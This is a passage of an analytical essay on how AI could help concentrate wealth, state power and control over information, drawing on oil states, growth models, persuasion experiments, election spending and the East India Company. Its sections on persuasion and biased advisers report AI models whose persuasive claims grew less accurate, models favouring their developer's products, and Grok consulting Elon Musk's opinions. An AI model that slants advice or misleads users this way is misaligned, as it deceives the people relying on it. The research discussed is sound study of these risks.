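A second difficulty is that governments want more from people than taxes. The Intelligence Curse itself gives two reasons why the powerful care about us: we make them money, and we can affect whether they stay in power. AI revenue removes only the first reason. Retired people pay little tax on earnings, yet democratic governments look after them because they vote.

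Hadshar accepts in the 80,000 Hours interview that people in a country like the United States would probably keep the vote, and she expects some redistribution of AI wealth. She worries that elections would turn into a competition over who offers the best handouts, while a small group of rich people decided foreign policy and investment among themselves. People living on handouts could not strike, and future leaders might see less reason than today's to keep paying. She also doubts that rich countries would share much with poor ones, given how little they share now. This decline is plausible, but it would take more than money, because voters can take back the power they have given as long as they notice what is happening and the army respects the election result.

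### What oil states show

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Hadshar's two explanations are that Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and that it never came to depend on oil as much as the worst cases do. She puts oil at roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, which the ruling family runs as its personal wealth.

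Hadshar has the order right, but these are rough figures given from memory, and the official ones move with the price of oil. Norway's 30% is fair for an ordinary recent year, but its share was much lower in 2020, when prices collapsed, and much higher in 2022, when gas prices soared. Saudi Arabia's finance ministry reported oil revenue of about 757 billion riyals in 2024 out of a total of 1,259 billion, or 60%, well below the 75% that Drago and Laine give. Kuwait is closer to 90%, so a single figure for the Gulf hides large differences. For Equatorial Guinea, 90% fits the boom years better than the present, since its output has fallen a long way.

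Her two explanations are hard to separate, because good institutions can reduce dependence on oil. Norway puts its oil income into a fund, now worth over $1.7 trillion, and aims to spend only the expected real return, about 3% a year. Ministers therefore can't spend most of the money, and the budget still relies on taxpayers. A weaker democracy might have spent it all and become more dependent.

Comparisons across countries give some support to the first explanation. Masi and Ricciuti, in a 2019 study that The Intelligence Curse cites, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Individual countries fit this pattern less neatly. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, but its institutions did not keep it democratic. Timor-Leste had almost no institutions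 when it became independent in 2002, and petroleum money has paid for most of its budget for much of the time since, yet it has changed governments several times through elections. Dependence on oil money doesn't by itself determine whether a country stays democratic, and prior institutions help but don't guarantee it. Neither explanation has been tested on anything like a rich democracy that gets 90% of its revenue from AI.

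Dictatorships with similar incomes also treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither changed rulers in that time. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had to win people over.

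If this is right, Omanis got their clinics because they were a threat to the ruler, even though the treasury did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because they expect AI to help governments spot plots early and put down uprisings with cheap drones, and a ruler who gave way under threat could return to repression once the threat had passed. But this argument relies on more than money, since the curse is at its worst when the state has also automated its police and army.

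A low share of income for workers is not enough to destroy a democracy. *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) reports International Labour Organization figures showing that workers receive 30.2% of GDP in Saudi Arabia, 27.5% in Qatar and 29.6% in Ireland. Ireland's figure is so low because foreign multinationals book enormous profits there, which has distorted its statistics but not made it any less democratic.

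### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose it starts with 25% of world output, a ratio of 1 to 3 with the rest of the world. To reach 99%, it needs a ratio of 99 to 1, which is 297 times higher. If it grows at 30% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. The country passes half of world output in about 5 years and reaches 99% in about 24. If it grows at only 10% a year, reaching 99% takes about 87 years.

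These rates are illustrative. No large economy has ever grown at 30% for long, and China grew at around 10% for only about three decades. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world learns nothing from the leader.

Tom Davidson gives a reason why the gap might widen by itself in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today an economy can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly. With advanced AI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson models this with the equation

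Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's initial output and k a constant. Take an economy of size 2 and another of size 1, with k set at 0.01, so that they start by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years the larger is 3 times the size of the smaller. After 40 years it is 6 times the size, and after 49 years 51 times. In year 50 the equation makes the larger economy infinite, which only shows that some physical limit must stop the process earlier. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

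One objection Davidson considers is that if the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single unit, so a country with 25% of world output faces a bloc with 75%. A country must therefore start with more than half of world output or belong to a bloc that has it, as the United States and its allies already do. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%.

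No country makes everything it needs, and a leader that suddenly stopped trading would suffer too. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. But the leader would keep its share of the smaller total, and it would soon recover the loss if its economy were doubling every year.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the last century. American AI companies would also want to sell to factories in Germany and elsewhere, so the new robots might well be built there. A government determined to outgrow the world would have to stop its companies from making these sales, at great cost to them. Davidson thinks this might happen if an American-led bloc tightened its export controls against authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had already seized the government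 in a coup, in which case the power grab would come before the economic dominance.

One reader disputes this in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argues that most secrets leak through people, and a company staffed by AI would have hardly any. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, provided it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

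That is a large proviso. Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his analysis, but governments that could see they were about to become irrelevant would have strong reasons to use force or cut off supplies. Many could do so well before the leader reached 99%. Several have nuclear weapons, and others control parts of the chip supply chain. The leader might avoid this by growing too fast for others to react, by convincing them that it meant no harm, or by becoming strong enough to deter them. Deterrence would depend on military power, even if the leader's wealth paid for it.

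Growth on Earth must eventually slow down, and then other countries could catch up with the leader. Davidson argues that the leader could stay ahead by using its temporary advantage to claim the resources of the solar system, where most of the available energy is, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

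Davidson also finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital, before a rival caught up. That capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. When he wrote the essay, he expected each doubling to take about a year, so the company would need almost nine years, which would give rivals and regulators plenty of time. He now thinks fast enough doubling is more likely than he did then. Even with fast doubling, the government would have to let the company grow this large, and it would have strong security reasons not to.

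Even a country that succeeded might be a democracy of hundreds of millions of people, and a small group would still have to take control of it.

### Does AI favour one very large organisation?

Companies stop growing partly because people are hard to coordinate. When a firm grows from ten people to a hundred, the number of pairs who might need to coordinate rises from 45 to 4,950. People also have their own aims, so a big firm needs layers of managers to check their work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued in 2019 that AI would remove most of this difficulty. A company staffed by copies of one system, all working for the same person, would keep the existing advantages of size, such as spreading fixed costs, without the main disadvantage. It could keep growing and take over industry after industry.

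A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* called this the most important argument about economic dominance and noted that Hadshar had left it out. She replied that she wasn't sure it was true. Many specialised systems might do better than a single one, and an organisation made of identical copies could be less inventive and might fail everywhere at once. Even if the argument is true, she thinks it leads to concentrated power only when there is also a big gap in capability. If lots of people have equally good AI and discover that one big system works best, they can all build one, so there is no reason to expect any of them to dominate.

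This reply works better for countries than for companies. Suppose ten companies have the same AI but one has ten times the capital of the others. If efficiency always increases with size, the largest company can produce more cheaply and buy the others out, although its AI is no better. Unequal wealth would then have the effect that Hadshar attributes to unequal capability. Competition law exists to prevent this, so it would happen only if a government were unable or unwilling to enforce the law.

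### Who protects the rich?

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in 2003. He ran the oil company Yukos, funded opposition parties and had confronted President Putin on television about corruption. That October, armed agents boarded his plane at an airport in Siberia and arrested him. The tax authorities demanded billions of dollars from Yukos and then auctioned off its main oil-producing subsidiary. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company a few days later. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. A tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion in 2014, and they have been trying to collect it ever since.

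China's government left Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, most of his money but took away the power that came with it. In October 2020 he criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to make the largest share offering in history, and the authorities stopped it two days before trading was due to start. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. In 2023 Ma, who is still a billionaire, gave up control of Ant, where his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%.

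Both men lived under governments that courts could not restrain, so their cases are a hard test of whether wealth can protect its owner. In a country with independent judges, Yukos might have won. But then the judges would have been protecting Khodorkovsky, rather than his money, and judges can also rule against the rich or uphold a law that taxes or breaks up their companies. Wealth has been most effective against weak states. Khodorkovsky acquired Yukos in the mid-1990s for a few hundred million dollars, when Yeltsin's government was short of money and needed the support of businessmen. Once the state had recovered, that fortune gave him little protection.

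AI could, in one respect, make it easier for governments to seize the wealth of the rich. When a government seizes a software company today, the engineers may leave and take much of its value with them. An AI company with hardly any staff would consist mostly of computers and files, so officials who took over its data centres and could control the systems would have nearly everything. Data centres are also large, fixed and dependent on the electricity grid, so a company can't easily move them out of a government's reach.

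AI might help the owners in other respects. A government whose offices run on a company's systems could damage itself by attacking the company. Davidson expects a firm seeking dominance to encourage this dependence while lobbying and fighting antitrust cases. The company might also grow so quickly that the government understood the danger too late. Finally, it could build or buy machines to defend its property by force. Its owner would then have an army and no longer need the state's protection, and using that army to keep the police out would be a power grab.

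Wealth therefore seems more useful for starting to concentrate power than for completing the process. It could give a company or country a lead that others would find hard to reverse, especially if AI made growth as fast as Davidson thinks possible. To turn that lead into control that nobody could contest, whoever held it would need a government to stand aside, an army to obey them, or a public that didn't realise what was happening in time to stop it.

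## Is the loss of epistemic capacity enough on its own?

The public can fail to notice that a company or government is becoming too powerful even if nobody is trying to deceive them. Events may move too fast to follow, or only a few organisations may have the means to analyse them. Unlike deception, which usually serves the deceiver's purposes, this unplanned confusion helps whoever is already ahead.

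### Secrecy, speed and unequal access

Secrecy about what AI systems can do is nearly always deliberate, but the motive may be innocent. Executives and officials who want power have an obvious reason to hide their systems' abilities, while others may stay quiet because a full description would help competitors or criminals. Either way, outsiders don't know what the systems can do, and the people who do know gain an advantage, even if they didn't want one. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that outsiders may struggle to learn who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals large organisations have made with each other. She thinks that even if some of this came out, it might be hard to tell ordinary collusion among business leaders from collusion that would permanently deprive everyone else of influence. Computing power is probably the hardest of these things to hide, since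 large data centres are visible from the air and need a great deal of electricity.

Change can become too fast to follow without anyone intending it. Hadshar expects companies and governments to compete harder over military systems and automated research than over tools that help people understand events, so those tools may arrive late. The people with the best AI would gain most from the delay, because they would have the best chance of keeping up. Forethought also considers a worse case, in which change is so fast that nobody can understand events even with the best tools. But very rapid progress leaves less time to exploit the confusion. Hadshar points out that gaining power through people's beliefs is slow, and she expects epistemic interference to matter more if AI advances at a moderate pace than if one project suddenly leaps ahead.

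Unequal access to good analysis can also arise without anyone planning it. Governments and companies such as Google and OpenAI hold enormous amounts of data, which they can use to train better models and to discover things about the world. Hadshar thinks AI will probably make it easier for most people to find out what is true, but she worries about the gap between them and the most powerful. A regulator who understands mergers twice as well as before will still lose to a company that understands them ten times as well. The gap would matter less where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, because a regulator with a weaker AI could verify the company's claims. Forecasts and strategic advice, however, are hard to check.

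### What the persuasion experiments found

Persuasion campaigns need someone to run them, and they benefit whoever runs them best. 80,000 Hours imagines a campaign that studies each member of Congress separately and offers them arguments, money and AI help with re-election. The money and help would be closer to bribery than persuasion, so most of the relevant evidence is about the arguments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models, which had been told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the last experiment, the leading models moved opinion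 by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also measured what makes a model more persuasive. In the table below, "post-training" means the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large amount of text.

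| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

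Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size helped less than methods that people can apply to a model small enough to run on a laptop. The few organisations able to run the largest models therefore have less of an advantage than if size mattered most. This makes a monopoly on persuasion less likely and competition among many groups more likely. Personal information also had only a small effect, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will work out each person's weak points and exploit them.

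Filling the conversation with factual claims persuaded people most. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants seem to have responded reasonably to what looked like a lot of evidence, but hardly anyone could check that many claims in a nine-minute conversation.

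A preprint by Hackenburg and others, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI persuades better than human experts in written conversation. Experts may be more persuasive in person than in writing, so this doesn't show that AI would beat them face to face. But even an AI system that only matched the experts would be useful to a campaign, because a campaign can hire only a few experts but can run many copies of the system.

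### From an experiment to an election

Hackenburg's experiments measured changes in agreement, which are not equivalent to changes in votes. The participants were paid to take part, and nobody argued the other side. Suppose a campaign persuaded 2% of an electorate to have one such conversation each, and each conversation moved that person's opinion by 10 points. Average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.2 points, and less than 0.1 points of that shift would remain a month later. That could matter in a very close referendum, but it would not give anyone control of a country.

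Opinions about well-known candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American presidential election. The larger effect was about 4 points on a 100-point scale, when a model argued for Harris to people who leaned towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the effects were closer to 10 points. The experiments took place during real campaigns but measured what people said they would do.

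*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence from opinions to behaviour. But political action alone doesn't change the law, which also depends on parties, legislators and courts, and on how many people the campaign reaches. Reach may be the tightest limit for now, a point made in the title of a December 2025 paper, "exposure matters more than persuasiveness". Most people have no reason to spend nine minutes with a campaign's chatbot, but many already spend longer than that with an AI assistant they chose.

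### Biased advisers

A company could deliberately train its AI assistant to give advice that favours the company. Forethought thinks this bias could also arise through carelessness, for example if a company used its own profits as a training signal without considering the effect on the assistant's advice. The company would benefit in both cases, and so would any government able to give it orders.

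The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), a survey covering 48 countries and territories, found that only 7% of people used AI chatbots for news in a given week, rising to 15% among those under 25. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, mostly faulty sources or plain mistakes. Such errors make people less well informed, but they don't push everyone toward the same views.

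Researchers have also found consistent slants. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to political questions, and on most questions both Republicans and Democrats thought the answers leaned left. Hadshar's example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. She describes it as an overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had changed this. The episode suggests that crude bias is easy to spot, at least when a model shows its working, but it is weak evidence of how much subtle bias people miss.

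Researchers have done some testing for bias towards the developer. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test models for manipulative behaviour, including "brand bias", or favouring the developer's products. It tested models from five leading companies and found this bias in some of them. Recommending the developer's chatbot over a rival's is very different from slanting advice about whether the government should break up the developer. The second kind of bias would matter far more for the concentration of power, and it is harder to test because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

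### Are people hard to mislead?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that people overestimate how gullible others are. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), he, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply this to AI. They argue that false stories were already abundant and cheap to produce before AI, and that low demand limits their influence. Most people get their news from established outlets and see little misinformation. More realistic fakes would add little, since crude ones already satisfy the people who look for them. There is also little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes a great difference.

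Hackenburg's experiments partly support this. Personal information hardly made the models more persuasive, and facts worked better than psychological technique. But the participants did change their minds, and some of the change lasted. Mercier would probably expect people to respond to apparently good arguments, since he thinks they judge what they hear by its plausibility and its source. The problem arises when people have good reason to trust a source on most subjects but can't tell which one it gets slightly wrong.

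In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar about Mercier's findings. Hadshar replied that people may get their news from the mainstream media now, but she doesn't expect this to last. She thinks events and information will come so fast that people will need AI systems to decide what deserves their attention. Qureshi doubted that anyone would trust ChatGPT on the subject of OpenAI. Hadshar answered that people could once have said the same about the internet, but have since learned what to believe there and what to ignore. She thinks distrust will lead people to stop using AI systems that are obviously terrible, but will protect them less from systems that are useful and a little biased.

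She also thinks the general public may be the wrong group to worry about. Journalists and judges check the powerful more directly, so she is more interested in how reporters will find things out in 10 or 20 years, and how the Supreme Court will analyse information. This argument answers Mercier better than the forecast about the public, which the survey figures don't yet support. A biased system that a few hundred judges and their clerks relied on could do more damage than one that misled millions of people about the news.

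However, courts and newspapers have some protection. Judges hear from opposing sides, who can use different AI systems and have a strong incentive to expose each other's mistakes. Competing newspapers have a similar incentive. A slant would therefore have to be present in most available systems to escape notice, and the market for leading models is currently less concentrated than most of the AI supply chain. Competition would do least to correct a bias that all developers shared, such as a tendency to play down the case for regulating them.

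### What cheap persuasion would do to politics

If persuasion became cheap, the people in power might not use it to win everyone over. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a governing elite that chooses between two policies, needs majority support for its choice and can pay to change public opinion. Persuading many people costs disproportionately more than persuading a few. The elite also knows that circumstances may change and that it may want the opposite policy next year.

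A single elite can gain by weakening a majority that agrees with it. Suppose getting its preferred policy is worth 100 to the elite, and moving a share x of the public costs 1,000x², so that moving 10 percentage points costs 10 and moving 40 costs 160. This year the elite wants policy A, which 60% of people support, and there is an even chance that next year it will want policy B. If it does nothing now, it has an even chance of having to spend 10 next year to win a majority for B, so its expected cost is 5. If it instead spends 1.1 now to reduce support for A to about 57%, its expected cost next year falls to 2.2, for a total of 3.3. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". By polarisation he means how evenly the public is divided, not how much the two sides dislike each other.

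Now suppose that 90% of people support A. Reversing such a large majority next year would cost more than the policy is worth, and weakening it in advance is also slightly too expensive, so the elite leaves opinion alone and accepts that it may not get its way. If AI halves the cost of persuasion, weakening the majority becomes worthwhile, and the elite's best choice is to bring support for A down to about 77% this year.

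Rivalry can reverse the effect. When two elites with opposite aims take turns in office, an evenly divided public is also cheap for the next government to win over. The elite in office may therefore prefer to push opinion so far towards its own side that its rival won't pay to push it back. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock". In the example, 82% support would be enough at the original price, because a rival would have to move opinion by about 32 points, at a cost of just over 100. At half the price, the elite would need about 95%. Cheaper persuasion makes opinion easier to move but also raises the support an elite needs to deter its rival, so polarisation could rise or fall.

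A more united public would not necessarily be better informed, since in both versions of the model somebody is manufacturing its opinions. The model also doesn't specify whether the elite is selfish or public-spirited, so a well-meaning government would face the same temptation. Most importantly, Kunievsky assumes that the elite already governs. His model describes what rulers would do with cheap persuasion and does not explain how anyone could use it to become a ruler. Majority rule would stop restraining an elite if persuasion cost almost nothing and only that elite could use it, but rivals who could persuade people just as cheaply could undo its work.

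### Confusion does not choose a ruler

80,000 Hours concludes that epistemic interference in isolation "probably won't" produce extreme concentration of power. If nobody in a country could tell true reports from false ones, its generals, ministers and executives would all make more mistakes, but this would not determine which of them gained power. Rulers can also be misled. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao Zedong, who had made officials afraid to tell the truth, kept power through the party and the army, which he had controlled long before the famine. Forethought suggests that a company or state could similarly pollute public information and then train its own AI systems on the result, though Forethought thinks such elites might also manage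 to keep good information for themselves.

A possible exception is persuasion so powerful that others hand over control. A candidate who could persuade almost anybody might win office lawfully and then talk legislators into removing every limit on him. He would have gained power by the epistemic route alone, without force or a fortune. Existing AI is far less persuasive than that. It shifts views by about ten points per conversation in good conditions, more than half of that fades within a month, and rivals can get similar tools. For persuasion to be enough on its own, it would have to become much stronger and one group would have to keep it from rivals, which would probably take wealth or control of a government.

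The loss of epistemic capacity is therefore a poor way to start concentrating power. It is better suited to finishing the process, because a group that already controls a state's revenue or its AI systems may need only to stop other people from acting together. Hadshar deliberately makes only the optimistic case in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She argues that if everyone understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a majority in the legislature. Courts and legislators would also be bolder, because they respond to public opinion. But she accepts that a very powerful executive could still ignore public opinion, or make a deal with powerful companies against the public interest. So people can lose power even when they understand what is happening, as many people in Myanmar did in 2021.

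This is consistent with Hadshar's suspicion that this pathway has an early point of no return. People might lose their last good chance to stop a process long before anyone completes it. Forethought's explanation is that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves, because the better people's information is, the better they are at recognising which sources deserve their trust. AI could strengthen this effect, because developers train new models partly on what older models have written, and because people's experience of early systems shapes what they will accept from later ones. Lukas Finnveden writes more cautiously in *Project ideas* that a bad enough situation "might not be self-correcting".

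The evidence that this would happen early is mixed. Hadshar cites research by Boese and colleagues finding that when democracies decline, the freedoms of expression and civil society usually decline first. She also notes that other scholars disagree about the order. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt put the capture of courts and law enforcement first.

Societies have also recovered from severe losses of epistemic capacity. Soviet citizens lived with censorship for almost seventy years, yet when Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed it in the late 1980s, newspapers and readers were soon discussing Stalin's crimes and the failures of the economy. Citizens had never been completely cut off, since they could listen to foreign radio, pass banned books around and see what was missing from the shops. Forethought agrees that outside sources like these limit how distorted people's beliefs can become, but it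 worries that AI could make them harder to reach. It also notes that distorting the truth has always required willing accomplices, who may refuse as the lies get worse, and that AI could do their work instead. Even so, one government would find it hard to keep its people confused while other countries published freely. An early point of no return is more plausible if most of the world comes to rely on the same two or three AI systems.

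## How do wealth and armed state power feed each other?

None of the three routes seems likely to concentrate power alone, so a lot depends on how much success in one helps with another. Wealth and state power have helped each other for centuries. Rich people and firms pay for political influence, and governments decide who may own property, sell goods and collect taxes. If each reliably produced more of the other, even a modest lead in one could become very hard to reverse.

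### Buying political power

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to gain political power. A firm with few competitors earns extra profits that it can spend on politics, and those profits depend on rules a government could change, such as patents, tariffs and merger law. If a regulation were worth $1 billion a year to an industry, a monopolist would get the whole billion and could sensibly spend $100 million on lobbying for it. If a hundred equal firms shared the market, each would gain only $10 million, and would gain it even if only the others lobbied, so each would have less reason to lobby.

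Political influence can then protect the market power that paid for it. Zingales calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the bankers who dominated Florence in the fifteenth century. Akimitsu cites it as a reason to worry about the AI supply chain, where some firms have no competitors. The Medici's own wealth and power did not keep growing together, though. Their bank collapsed in 1494, when Florence drove the family out. They returned in 1512 with the backing of Spanish troops and later became dukes, although they no longer had the bank.

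Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson take up a related puzzle in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), which is why democratic reforms sometimes leave an old elite's privileges intact. They distinguish de jure power, which law or office grants, from de facto power, which comes from money, force or organisation. Each period of their model has four steps:

1. The society starts out either democratic or not.
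2. Members of the elite decide how much to spend on de facto power, for example on lobbying, bribes or hired gunmen.
3. The citizens turn out to be well or badly organised, which nobody can predict. In a democracy they also have a fixed de jure advantage.
4. The stronger side chooses the economic rules, such as whether workers are free to seek better wages, and decides whether the next period will be democratic.

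The elite wins if its power, φX, is at least as great as the citizens' power, ω + η. X is the elite's total spending, φ is the power each unit of spending buys, ω is the citizens' unpredictable strength, and η is the advantage democracy gives them (zero in a nondemocracy). The elite spends until the improvement in its chances from one more unit is no longer worth the cost. Winning is worth the same to the elite in either system, so it keeps φX − η the same by spending η/φ more under democracy. In the basic version of the model, this extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' advantage, and the elite gets the economic rules it wants as often as it would in a nondemocracy.

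A simplified example shows where this result stops holding. Suppose the elite acts as one and looks only one period ahead. Winning is worth 100, each unit of spending buys one unit of power, and an elite whose power exceeds η by z wins with probability 1 − (1 − z/100)².

| System | Elite's best spending | Chance of winning | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No democracy | 50 | 75% | 25 |
| Democracy, advantage of 20 | 70 | 75% | 5 |
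| Democracy, advantage of 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, the elite would have to spend 80 for an expected return of 75, so it gives up. A democratic reform therefore changes who governs only if it is large enough. Otherwise it changes only how much the elite spends.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. Freed slaves gained the vote, but the planters used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep control and went on paying very low wages. The planters regained control most completely after the federal government stopped using troops to protect black voters. How hard it was for the planters to hold de facto power therefore depended on whether a stronger outside government was willing to interfere.

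### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. The largest fund, Leading the Future, supports light national regulation in place of state laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to groups of its own, mainly for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Less money goes to direct lobbying of the federal government, on which Meta spent about $26 million in 2025 and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

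In the March primaries, a group affiliated with Leading the Future backed two Democratic House candidates in Illinois: Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First Action spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. These candidates had other advantages and problems, so the results are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

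The sums are small compared with what is at stake. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025 and spent less than 0.02% of that on lobbying. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why American companies in general don't spend far more if they can simply buy policy. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, not because they expect a return.

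A less comforting explanation, from the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, is that donors can get what they want by threatening to fund a politician's opponent, so they rarely have to pay. Leading the Future announced that it would spend millions against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Such an announcement can make other legislators more cautious whoever wins the race. If Chamon and Kaplan are right, the spending figures understate AI companies' influence. But the threats should partly cancel out when rich AI companies support opposing sides, as they have in 2026.

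### What governments can do for wealth

Governments can make people rich or poor much more directly than rich people can use money to control governments. They can seize property, as Russia's did with Mikhail Khodorkovsky's oil company. They can award contracts, which sometimes also give a firm data or experience that its rivals lack, as happened when Chinese police forces bought facial recognition technology. They can also require licences and grant them only to their friends.

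Tunisia under President Ben Ali is unusually well measured because the state confiscated his family's companies after the 2011 revolution and researchers could examine the records. Bob Rijkers, Caroline Freund and Antonio Nucifora identified 220 firms connected to the family, which produced about 3% of private-sector output but earned about 21% of private-sector profits. The firms were most successful in industries such as telecommunications and air transport, where newcomers needed a permit or foreigners could not freely invest. Ben Ali sometimes signed new restrictions covering industries his relatives had entered. The family lost the firms once he fell, so their wealth had depended on his power more than it had helped him keep it.

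In August 2025, the American government also got two AI chip makers, Nvidia and AMD, to agree to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. Unlike in Ben Ali's case, the money was meant for the Treasury and not for a ruler's family. But the deal showed that some of the world's richest companies would pay the government for a licence when they had no other way to reach a market.

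### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company is a clear historical case of wealth and armed power increasing each other. The British trading company already had its own troops when it defeated the rulers of Bengal and their allies in 1757 and 1764. In August 1765, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect revenue, mostly from land, in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

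In September, Robert Clive, who governed Bengal for the Company, wrote to the directors that he expected revenue of 25 million rupees in the coming year. Soldiers and officials would cost at most 6 million in peacetime. The nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler, would receive 4.2 million and the emperor 2.6 million. That would leave 12.2 million rupees (about £1.65 million), about twice the cost of the army and administration. The Company, which had been shipping silver from Britain to pay for Indian cloth, could now use Indian taxes to buy the cloth and recruit Indian soldiers.

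The Company had about 3,000 troops in 1750, 26,000 in 1763 and 67,000 in 1778. In the neighbouring state of Awadh, more troops led to more revenue. The Company stationed soldiers there and charged Awadh's ruler for them. The charges rose, and he fell behind on the payments. In 1801, under pressure from a Company army, he gave up about half his territory in place of the payments. That land yielded about 13.5 million rupees a year, more than half of what Clive had expected from Bengal in 1765, and this revenue could support further campaigns. By the early nineteenth century the Company had well over 150,000 troops.

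But Clive's forecast was too optimistic. Wars cost far more than peacetime garrisons, and the Company's employees diverted a great deal of money to themselves. A famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions of people. The Company still enforced its tax demands so harshly that, according to its governor, Warren Hastings, it collected more in 1771 than in 1768. Its shareholders had also raised their dividend, and the British government had begun to charge it £400,000 a year to keep its new possessions. When credit became scarce in London in 1772, the Company could not pay its bills and asked the government for help.

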